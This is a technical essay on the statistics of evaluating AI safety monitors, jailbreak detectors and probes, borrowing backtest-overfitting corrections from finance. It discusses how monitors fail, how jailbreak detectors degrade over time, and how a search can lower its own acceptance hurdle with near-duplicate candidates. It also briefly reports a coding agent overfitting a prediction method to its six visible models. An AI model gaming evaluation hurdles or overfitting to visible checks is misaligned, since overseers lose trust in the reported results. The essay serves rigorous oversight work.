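A probe either flags a case or doesn't, so the standard error of its detection rate depends only on that rate and the number of independent cases. This makes the skewness and kurtosis terms of the deflated Sharpe ratio unnecessary. The formula for the best of N trials still applies, with detection rates in place of Sharpe ratios.

The baseline has to change, however. A trading strategy is compared with a worthless one, which has a Sharpe ratio of zero, but a new probe has to beat the monitor already in use. Only the cases on which the two disagree matter. Suppose the new probe catches 14 cases that the old monitor missed and misses 5 that it caught. McNemar's test treats these 19 cases as tosses of a fair coin, and the chance of at least 14 heads is 3.2%. Holm's method and the other corrections for p-values apply to such results unchanged. If this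 probe was the best of twenty, Bonferroni's correction would lower the limit from 5% to 0.25%, and the probe would fail.

Test cases also come in families, because testers often write several versions of one attack. A probe that misses one version tends to miss the others. Suppose the 200 cases are five versions each of 40 attacks, with a correlation of 0.5 between versions. The variance of the detection rate triples (1 + 4 × 0.5), so the 200 cases give only as much information as about 67 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 3.2 points to 5.6. The formula still works with this larger standard error, and a resampling test should draw whole families. In the simulations in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026), allowing for families made standard errors 1.4 to 2.1 times as large.

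Keeping families of near-duplicates together when splitting the data can also change which probe a team picks. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that doing so changed the chosen layer or training penalty in 10 of 20 selections. Each change affected the AUROC by at most 0.0032, so the probes performed almost equally well.

Trials are harder to count in AI than in trading because the choices of prompt, layer, random seed and threshold multiply. For example, three prompts, 32 layers, five seeds and four thresholds make 1,920 combinations. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026), a study of investment agents, multiplied 2,916 configurations by five seeds and used the result, 14,580, as its number of trials. This was the number of possible combinations, not of actual runs. None of the study's performance margins survived the correction for that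 many trials.

As in trading, counting every trial separately makes the correction too strict when trials overlap. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) uses a layer-32 probe because that layer scored marginally highest, but nearby layers did about as well. Seeds count as trials only if the team picks the best one, since averaging over seeds reduces noise. The exact count matters less than the overlap. Going from 2,916 to 14,580 trials raises the hurdle by only 11%, while a correlation of 0.76 between trials halves the inflation in the best score.

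Choices made on data other than the test set don't count as trials. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 32 layers using only its training set, so the search could not inflate its test scores. For choices made on the test set, a team can use resampling instead of counting trials if it has kept every variant's result on every case. If the history is incomplete, the team can present its intervals as conditional on the variants in the study. *QuantCortex* (2026), a system for auditing trading backtests, does this for the strategies it studies.

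The formula is unreliable for rare failures. Suppose twenty monitors each miss 5% of the most dangerous cases, and the company has 50 such cases. The formula predicts that the best monitor will catch almost 101% of them. An exact calculation gives each monitor an 8% chance of catching all 50. If misses are independent, the chance that at least one of the twenty does so is 80%, so a perfect score from the best of them is weak evidence.

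The company should instead use the exact sample-size rule for thresholds, with the allowed error divided by the number of monitors:

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ 0.05 / 20,

where α is the highest acceptable miss rate and n is the number of cases. To certify a miss rate of at most 5%, a monitor picked from twenty must catch 117 independent cases without a miss, compared with 59 for a monitor chosen in advance. For a 1% limit, the requirement rises from 299 to 597. This rule is valid however closely related the monitors are, but it covers only the kinds of failure in the test set. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses the harder problem of failures that testers have not yet seen.

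### Corrections in AI research so far

Researchers have begun to apply multiple-testing corrections to AI benchmarks, mostly in 2026. Mandujano Reyes compared six language models on the same 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three still did after the Bonferroni or Holm correction. In a simulation of four equally good models, uncorrected tests found at least one false difference 19% of the time. The rate would have been 26% if the six tests had been independent, but they were correlated because each model appeared in three of them. *evalci* (2026), a software library, applied Holm's method to all 36 pairs of nine models on MMLU and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant.

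Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied searches for better prompts, using 11 models and questions in mathematics and law. When they scored the best prompt on the same cases used to pick it, the result was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference figure. Much of the larger gaps comes from how the reference is calculated rather than from luck. It is a weighted average of the shortlisted prompts that gives a prompt with 40% accuracy only slightly more weight than one with 30%, so a prompt that really is better will score above it. They also repeatedly picked the best prompt on some of the cases and scored it on the rest, and the original scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points above the results of this fairer test.

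Monitors have received much less attention. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) uses a split like the one Guan and colleagues used to remove selection bias from one monitoring measure. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) applies false-discovery methods to the search for unwanted AI behaviours. It is hard to find published work that adjusts a probe's detection rate downward to account for all the layers, prompts and seeds tried.

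The need will grow as AI systems run more of these searches themselves. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to predict a model's score on 107 computer tasks from just 32 of them. It tried 34 methods, using results from six models. Its validation error fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, but the error on a seventh model, which the agent had no access to, rose from 3.90 to 4.00. One extra model is a small test, but the agent had clearly fitted its method to the first six.

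An automated system may also build on its lucky results. *AutoLR* (2026), which describes automated research on recommendation systems, points out that an accepted change becomes the baseline for later experiments, so one false improvement can affect all of them. However, *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) found that the successful strategies of AI research agents seemed to be fairly simple, which limits overfitting. The agents did overfit when they had access to individual validation cases and were told to maximise the score aggressively.

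### A complete ledger of trials

The closest tests of the trading corrections under automated search come from trading. In *What survives honest evaluation?* (Gençay, 2026), the language model GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies for trading American shares. It could build strategies only from approved tools, none of which contained later information, and the system recorded every strategy it evaluated. The search used data from 2017 to 2021, and the final test used data from 2022 to 2025.

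The ledger ended with 102 trials. The best strategy had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.69, but the hurdle was by then 1.21, which gave a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.86, below the usual pass mark of 0.95. In the final test its Sharpe ratio was 0.18, and it earned 4.7% over four years, while simply holding the shares earned 40.8%. The probability of backtest overfitting had been only 1%, because the strategy kept its rank among mostly losing alternatives. A search with a second model, Claude Sonnet 5, also failed, and its best strategy's Sharpe ratio fell from 0.44 to −0.33 in the final test.

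Gençay also planted a strategy that used the next day's return. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the first period and 51.5 in the final test, and its deflated Sharpe ratio was 1.00. Deflation corrects for luck, so it doesn't remove an advantage that comes from later information, which persists as long as the information keeps leaking. A monitor that used the suspended-account field would pass the equivalent test for the same reason.

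The results don't prove that the rejected strategies were worthless. In five shorter searches, every winner made money in the final test, with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70, but none passed deflation. Simply holding the shares gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.60, so these strategies may have earned little beyond the market's rise. Gençay calculates that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years of fresh data for its estimated ratio to be two standard errors above zero.

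### When the search can move its own hurdle

Gençay (2026) moved the correction inside the search in a second study, *Can a search hold its own bar?*. A candidate counted as a discovery only if it beat a hurdle calculated from the number and spread of the search's trials so far. Of 37 searches with this rule, 36 reported no discovery, while all 16 searches without it reported a strategy. The one accepted strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.58 in the final test, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to 1.54.

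A weakness of this arrangement is that adding a mediocre candidate can lower the hurdle. The hurdle is the spread of the trial scores multiplied by a factor that rises with the number of trials. Adding a candidate whose score equals the average of the N earlier ones reduces the spread by a fraction of about 1/(2N), but raises the other factor by only about 1/(2N ln N). After 30 trials, the spread falls by 1.7% and the other factor rises by 0.5%, so the hurdle falls by about 1.2%.

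Gençay tested this by inserting 30 mediocre near-duplicates into 12 recorded searches, which lowered the hurdle by a median of 0.18. Setting a minimum value for the spread reduced the fall to 0.05, and a rule that the hurdle could never decrease eliminated the fall.

A script generated the many near-duplicates, so they don't show that a language model would exploit the weakness on its own. GPT-4.1's share of near-duplicates was 69% when it received the hurdle as feedback and 65% when it didn't. The share was 64% when the hurdle could not fall. Each figure is the median of only three searches, and the difference almost disappeared under other definitions of a near-duplicate.

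A team that tests probes could lower its hurdle in the same way by adding many similar layers to its ledger. This would be easier if the team counted only effectively independent trials, because duplicates would then reduce both the count and the spread. In Gençay's searches, about 100 trials amounted to 6 to 8 independent ones by one measure and 10 to 32 by another. The live hurdle used the full count, which made it stricter but harder to manipulate.

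### How many real effects do strict rules reject?

Neither of those studies planted a real but modest advantage, so they can't show how often correction rejects something useful. Zheng (2026), in *On the Boundary of Admission Gates*, planted such advantages in simulated strategies. In the basic design, five of 40 candidates have a real advantage. An ordinary search picks the candidate with the best past performance. The strict version picks only from candidates that pass four rules, including a deflated Sharpe ratio of at least 0.95, and picks nothing if none passes.

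The table shows results from 400 runs at each strength, using market movements from real Chinese funds. Strength is the size of the real advantage, measured in standard errors.

| Strength of the real advantage | Ordinary search picks a worthless strategy | Strict search picks anything |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 38.8% | 1.2% |
| 1.5 | 18.8% | 7.3% |
| 2.5 | 2.0% | 38.7% |
| 4.0 | 0.3% | 98.2% |

At a strength of 1.5, the ordinary search picked a real strategy in about 81 of every 100 runs and the strict search in 7. The strict rules prevented about 19 bad picks but lost 74 good ones, a ratio of roughly 1 to 4. At a strength of 2.5, they prevented 2 bad picks and lost 59 good ones, or about 1 to 30. At that strength, the strict rules make sense only if a bad pick does about 30 times as much damage as missing a good one.

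These ratios would probably look better for the strict rules if real advantages were rarer. If all 40 candidates were worthless, for example, every pick by the ordinary search would be bad. However, in a separate test with weaker advantages and fully artificial data, the strict search picked something in fewer than 2% of runs, and 40% of those picks were worthless.

Zheng found that when the rules were applied to total returns, they rejected every strategy with a real advantage, even at a strength of 4, because market swings hid the differences between strategies. Subtracting the market's average return fixed this. The equivalent in AI evaluation is to compare each probe with the existing monitor on the same cases, so that differences in difficulty between cases cancel out.

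### The cost of rejecting a useful monitor

The best argument against applying the trading standard to safety work is that rejecting a good monitor may leave a company's AI agents unwatched, while an investor who rejects a good strategy can keep the money in cash.

Suppose a new probe truly detects 75% of harmful cases and the old one 70%. Out of 200 harmful cases, the new probe catches on average 20 that the old one misses, and the old one catches 10 that the new one misses. The improvement has roughly a 57% chance of passing a single test at the 5% level. If the company corrects for twenty trials with Bonferroni's method, that chance falls to about 16%, so the company would usually keep the worse probe.

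A correction also doesn't have to change which probe the company uses. If all twenty probes cost the same to run, raise the same number of false alarms and looked equally promising beforehand, the one with the highest score is still the best choice, because subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change their order. The company can use that probe at once and publish the lower, corrected detection rate.

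A team may not need a correction when it tests an update to a monitor it has already selected. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, point out that luck inflates the selected monitor's score, which makes it harder for the update to appear better. They prove that a version of McNemar's test can reuse the selection cases and still keep the chance of accepting a useless update to 5%. Because the team already has the old monitor's results on those cases, it only has to run the update, so 256 new runs give 256 paired comparisons. With fresh cases, it would have to run both monitors on each case and would get only 128. The proof requires the team to choose its method for producing updates before it looks at the selection results.

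A lenient standard is reasonable for a probe that takes little compute and runs alongside existing safeguards, because a useless one mostly wastes reviewers' time. A lenient standard is much riskier if the company plans to stop human review or release a more dangerous model because of the probe's score. Relying on a bad probe would then remove existing protection, so the company should require the stricter evidence.

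## Does testing forward in time solve the problem?

Testing forward in time prevents look-ahead bias if the team freezes its monitor before the test period begins, but it does not stop the team from repeating the test until the result looks good. The standard method is walk-forward validation, which involves fitting on earlier data, testing on the next period, then moving both periods forward and repeating. A single split into earlier and later data, which *Backtesting with Historical Market Data* calls a vanilla backtest, gives only one test period.

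Each round of a walk-forward test can train on all the data so far (an expanding window) or only on a recent stretch of fixed length (a rolling window). Pimpale and colleagues used an expanding window in their backtest of capability forecasts. An expanding window is also the better default for monitors, because harmful cases are usually scarce and a rolling window discards some of them. A rolling window makes sense when training on old data makes the monitor less accurate.

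### Why shuffling fails on dated data

Tenfold cross-validation assigns cases to its ten parts at random, so near-copies end up in both the training and test data, as happened with the malware families. If an attacker tries five versions of one attack in the same week and one of them is in the test part, there is about a 99.99% chance that at least one of the other four is in the training data.

*The 10 Reasons Most Machine Learning Funds Fail* (López de Prado, 2017) compares data ordered by date to a row of blood samples in which someone has spilled some blood from each tube into the next nine. Tube 10 then contains blood from ten patients, so a laboratory can't treat the tubes as separate measurements.

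In finance, information leaks from training data into test data when labels cover overlapping periods. Suppose each day's label records whether the market rose over the following ten days. The labels for Monday and Tuesday share nine of their ten days. If daily returns are independent and bell-shaped, the two labels agree about 86% of the time. A model that had memorised Monday's label could therefore get Tuesday's right about 86% of the time with no forecasting skill, provided some input changes slowly enough for the model to recognise the two days as neighbours.

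López de Prado's first remedy is purging, which removes every training case whose label period overlaps that of a test case. If days 401 to 500 of a 1,000-day record are the test, purging removes nine training days on each side, 392 to 400 and 501 to 509.

The inputs can leak too. A 30-day average price on day 510 uses mostly prices from the test period. López de Prado therefore adds an embargo, a further gap after the test, and suggests that about 1% of the record is often enough. Here that removes days 510 to 519. No embargo is needed before the test, because training cases from before it contain only information that was already available when the test began. Walk-forward validation never trains on data from after the test, so it needs purging but no embargo.

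### A schedule for 24 weeks of logs

Suppose the company has 24 weeks of transcripts, and reviewers need two weeks to settle each label. Two rounds of walk-forward validation fit into the 24 weeks.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Train the monitor | Weeks 1–10 | Weeks 1–14 |
| Set the threshold | Weeks 11–14 | Weeks 15–18 |
| Freeze everything | End of week 16 | End of week 20 |
| Test | Weeks 17–20 | Weeks 21–24 |
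| Last test labels settle | End of week 22 | End of week 26 |

The freeze comes two weeks after the last calibration case because its label takes that long to become final. Round 1 leaves out weeks 15 and 16, a step called purging, because their labels become final only after the test has begun. Those labels are final by the second freeze, so round 2 can use them.

Because there is no gap between weeks 10 and 11, a long task can appear in both training and calibration. This can't leak anything from the test period, but the monitor may give the task's harmless steps unusually low scores in calibration. The threshold will then be too low and produce too many false alarms. Each task and its near-copies should go entirely into either training or calibration.

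At each freeze, the company should record:

- the monitor's exact files, and the version of the AI agent it watches;
- the training and calibration cases, with their labels as they stood that day;
- the threshold, and how many calibration cases scored above it;
- every variant tried so far, with its results;
- the rules for the test, including what counts as one case, how reviewers will look for missed harm and which figures the company will publish.

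It can also give an outsider a cryptographic hash of these files, a short code computed from their contents that changes if anyone edits them. The outsider can later use the hash to confirm that the files are the originals without reading them.

Suppose the monitor catches 18 of 20 harmful cases in round 1 and 14 of 20 in round 2. The company may report 90% for weeks 17–20, 70% for weeks 21–24, and 80% overall, along with the false-alarm rates, but not the 90% alone. It also should not say that the monitor is getting worse, since a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in four.

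The two rounds tested different monitors with different thresholds, so the 80% describes the procedure rather than any one monitor. It applies to a company that retrains every four weeks and uses thresholds that are two to six weeks old. A company that retrains once a quarter would need longer test periods. For this reason, the extended *TESSERACT* lets testers choose the period, such as the upcoming three months. If the company trains a third monitor on all 24 weeks and deploys it, that monitor will not have been tested yet.

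Before the second freeze, the team can look at settled labels from weeks 17 and 18. If the first monitor is failing, the team can change the design for round 2, as a real operator would. Round 1's result remains valid, but the overall figure then partly measures the team's judgement.

### A jailbreak detector over ten months

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested an AI monitor this way in *JailbreaksOverTime*. Their dataset has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month and not retrained missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later, an increase that a shuffled test would have hidden.

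They also retrained the detector every week, using its own verdicts as labels. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, and worked as well as weekly retraining on human labels for all earlier data. Such a detector doesn't have to wait for labels to settle. But it worked only because jailbreaks changed gradually, and it fails when a completely new kind appears.

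To catch new kinds of jailbreaks, Piet and colleagues built a second monitor that combines a suspected jailbreak with known harmful questions and checks whether a language model answers them. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector, but it found some new attacks that the retrained detector missed.

The decline over time is more convincing than the exact rates. The harmless requests came from a collection of real conversations, while the jailbreaks came from other sources, including a website where users voted on them. The detector may have partly learned to tell the sources apart, as the malware classifier Drebin did with app stores. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't adapt to the detector. They compared several retraining methods and frequencies on the same ten months of data, so an operator who picks the best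 combination needs data from later months to measure how well it works.

### What a forward test can miss

The schedule produces only two test periods. If each contains 20 harmful cases and the monitor catches 32 of the 40, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 91%. Using shorter periods would increase the number of test periods but not the number of harmful cases.

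Some harms won't occur during the test. If a certain kind of theft happens once a year on average, the chance that none happens in eight test weeks is about 86%. The company can plant synthetic attacks of that kind, but should report those results separately.

Early rounds also have little training data. Round 1 trains on only ten of the 24 weeks, so its result may understate how well a monitor trained on more weeks would perform. López de Prado calls this shortage of data one of three disadvantages of walk-forward tests.

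His other two are that a team can fit its method to the one sequence of events that happened, and that this sequence may not represent the future. His example is a share-trading strategy tested from January 2007. Until March 2009, the strategy learns from a mixture of rises and falls, and its recommendations are cautious. After that, a long rise dominates the data, and by 2017 the strategy mostly recommends buying. The same data in reverse order would produce a very different strategy. A monitor's result could similarly depend on whether one large attack campaign came before or after the first freeze.

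Selection bias returns if the team reruns the procedure. Suppose the team dislikes the result at the end of week 26, changes the probe, and repeats both rounds on the same weeks. Every training case still comes before every test case, but the team now knows which attacks the first probe missed. López de Prado estimates that it typically takes about 20 such repetitions to find a false investment strategy at the 5% significance level, even if every test is walk-forward. The team needs to test the revised probe on transcripts from after that probe was frozen.

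### Many histories from one record

López de Prado proposes combinatorial purged cross-validation to avoid relying on a single history. His book *Advances in Financial Machine Learning* (2018) distinguishes simulating how a strategy would have performed in the past, as walk-forward validation does, from simulating scenarios that did not happen, as the combinatorial method does.

The tester divides the record into N blocks in time order, uses every possible choice of k blocks as a test set, and trains on the rest after purging and an embargo. The number of splits is C(N, k), the number of ways to choose k blocks from N. Each split tests k blocks, so each block appears in

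(k/N) × C(N, k)

test sets. The tester can therefore assemble that many complete histories, each with one result per block. If the 24 weeks form six blocks of four weeks and each test uses two, there are 15 splits and five histories.

Five results show how much performance depends on the choice of training data, which a single walk-forward result can't. But they are not independent tests, because all five contain the same harmful cases and none contains an attack that didn't happen in the 24 weeks. Purging also discards a large share of such a short record. When labels take two weeks to settle, it removes half of each training block next to a test block.

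The main objection is that the method trains monitors on later data. In the six-block example, 24 of the 30 block tests use a monitor trained on data from after the test block. Purging removes overlapping labels but keeps later variants of an attack, from which the monitor can learn to recognise earlier ones.

López de Prado argues that training on later data matters less than people think. If it gave an unfair advantage, strategies tested backwards through history should systematically beat those tested forwards, and he says they don't. That may be true of markets, but in Pendlebury and colleagues' malware tests, both classifiers scored clearly higher when trained on later apps and tested on earlier ones than when tested forwards. The two splits cover different years, so the comparison is rough. Attackers build on earlier attacks, so later data probably contain more information about the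 past in security than in share trading.

Combinatorial tests are therefore more useful for choosing between designs than for predicting performance in use. The company could run them on weeks 1–14 to compare probes, then report only a forward test of the best one.

Choosing the best-scoring candidate still creates selection bias. Santoni, Jouanne and Scullin (2026), in *Equity Strategy Backtesting*, describe a trading platform that searches for good strategies and scores each one by combinatorial purged cross-validation. By default, it maintains 50 candidates for 20 generations, or up to about 1,000 evaluations. They point out that the winning score is still the highest of many noisy estimates, even though each estimate comes from held-out data.

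### Five objections to held-out data

*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, by Bailey and colleagues, raises five objections to held-out samples in general. The paper is about trading, and some of the objections apply to AI more than others.

They argue that if data are public, the researcher has probably already used the held-out part. This is a serious problem for public AI benchmarks, whose answers may be in a model's training data or easy to find online. It matters much less for a company's private transcripts, as long as nobody used them to train the monitor or the model it is built on.

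Even a researcher who never looked at the held-out data may know what happened in that period and design the method accordingly. For example, someone who builds a jailbreak detector today knows which tricks became popular in 2023. The problem is larger when the forecaster is a language model, because its training data may include reports of the outcomes. Researchers can avoid this problem by freezing the method before the events happen, but not by splitting old data by date.

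Small samples are a third problem. Bailey and colleagues cite a recommendation not to use held-out tests with fewer than 1,000 observations, which is about 20 years of data for a strategy that trades weekly. A monitor may review 1,000 transcripts in a day, but if only five of them are harmful, the test measures the false-alarm rate fairly well and the detection rate very poorly. A minimum sample size for monitors is therefore more useful if it counts harmful cases.

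A method can't learn from held-out data. Holding out the end of the record removes the most recent cases from training, and these are often the most relevant. Holding out the beginning instead means testing the method on the least relevant cases. Walk-forward validation reduces the loss of training data, because test weeks from one round become calibration or training weeks in a later one. Very rare harms remain a problem, because a team with six known cases of a certain attack, for example, has too few to both train and test well.

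Their last objection is that a held-out test ignores how many variants the researcher tried. This is right when the researcher can use the sample repeatedly, which is why the reusable holdout limits what each use reveals, but not when the sample is sealed and opened only once. Suppose a team tries 1,000 useless probes on development data and tests only the best one on sealed cases, at the 5% level. That probe has a 5% chance of passing, the same as if the team had tried only one. The number of trials matters again if the team tests ten finalists on the sealed sample, or if ten teams each open a sealed sample and only the successful team publishes.

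### Questions about events that have not happened yet

Testing on future events prevents look-ahead bias better than any split of old data, because nobody can know the answers when the forecasts are made. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks AI systems and people to forecast such events. It draws its questions from regularly updated statistics, such as share prices and conflict records, and from prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket.

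The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The top system came from Cassi AI. If it were as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap as large as the observed one would occur 41% of the time. The figures for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were 14% to 16%.

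"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal", because a system with only a handful of resolved questions would also be indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute acknowledges that the intervals are wide, and says the results are more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

The claim of parity also depends on human forecasts from 2024, when ForecastBench last collected them from superforecasters. The comparison therefore requires a statistical adjustment for how hard the questions were. The institute's earlier post *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* says that its first group of superforecasters and the latest models had no questions in common. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts they are compared with stay the same. The institute accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time,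 and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) identifies a different weakness in the market questions. Forecasters receive the current market price with each question, so a system could do well by copying it. By 11 August 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than the price they had received, and none beat it after a correction for 527 tests. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. In July, Cassi's system became the first named entry to rank above the superforecasters on these questions, but that is weak evidence of independent skill if neither can beat the price. Failing to beat the price doesn't show a lack of skill, because market prices are hard to beat and a correction for 527 tests would miss a small advantage.

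Other live results are less favourable to AI. A chart of Metaculus results in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* shows AI systems approaching the site's combined crowd forecast in May 2026 but still far behind its professional forecasters. The chart includes only ordinary commercial models, without the extra software that systems like Cassi's use for searching and combining forecasts, so it doesn't contradict ForecastBench.

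The earlier ForecastBench post extrapolated that AI would match superforecasters on dataset questions in June 2026, on market questions in August and overall in November. AI systems matched them on dataset questions in May, and one passed them on market questions in July. Both forecasts, which the institute had published in advance, were off by about a month. The overall date is harder to score because the July claim used the looser standard of statistical indistinguishability.

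### What waiting costs

A system has to wait 50 days to appear on ForecastBench's main leaderboard. It can appear on a preliminary leaderboard after about ten days, once 225 dataset questions have resolved. In July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, but it covers only dataset questions, which suit AI systems because the answers depend largely on looking up past data. A question about the next five years can't be scored for five years, so live contests provide little evidence about long-range forecasting.

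A live test may also have too few questions to show which forecaster is better. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes the AIA Forecaster, which had a Brier score of 0.108 in a backtest on two ForecastBench rounds, against 0.111 for the superforecasters. Its developers also tested it live on 64 markets in August 2025, but said the sample was too small to distinguish it from the market consensus. Suppose the difference between two forecasters' squared errors has a standard deviation of 0.1 across questions. With 64 independent questions, the standard error of the average difference would be 0.0125, about four times the 0.003 gap in the backtest. Reducing the standard error to half that gap would take about 4,400 questions.

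A live contest keeps later information out of training data, searches and question writing, but it can't stop a developer from entering many versions and advertising the best one. Dominus's correction for 527 tests responds to that problem.

### Writing the analysis down first

Preregistration means recording the method, the test cases and the standard for success before seeing the results. Santoni and colleagues did this for a score for how well the evidence supports a trading strategy. On artificial data, where they knew which strategies were good, the score's AUROC was 0.989.

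They then chose strategies using share prices from April 2016 to April 2018, fixed the analysis, and tested it once on held-back data from the following two years. Across 352 strategies, the correlation between the score and later performance was 0.013, with a 95% interval from −0.094 to 0.121. The AUROC for picking strategies with positive Sharpe ratios was 0.496, no better than guessing. The study had about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15, so it could have missed a weak relationship but probably not a strong one. Most of the strategies lost money, so it remains unclear whether the score would work on a more profitable group.

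The plan mattered most where departing from it was tempting. One of the two families of strategies had a correlation of 0.134 and a p-value of 0.036. Without a plan, a company could have published only that family's result. Santoni and colleagues reported it but drew no conclusion from it. After the test, they also found a better version of one of the score's components. They kept the original result as the official one and labelled the new calculation, which gave a correlation of 0.011, as exploratory.

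Testing on past data that researchers have not opened is still weaker than testing on future data, because they may already know what happened in that period. This is Bailey and colleagues' second objection, and the plan is an example of it. The researchers knew about the stock market crash of early 2020 and included a rule for handling it, which nobody could have written in April 2018. The rule made no difference here, because leaving out the crash gave the same correlation.

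Preregistering a monitor before deployment avoids this problem and requires little work. If the hypothetical company had given an outsider its threshold of 70 on 1 July and promised to publish the result at that threshold, it would have had to report in November that the monitor had 93% detection and 8% false alarms. It could still have proposed raising the threshold to 74 and tested that on transcripts from the following months.
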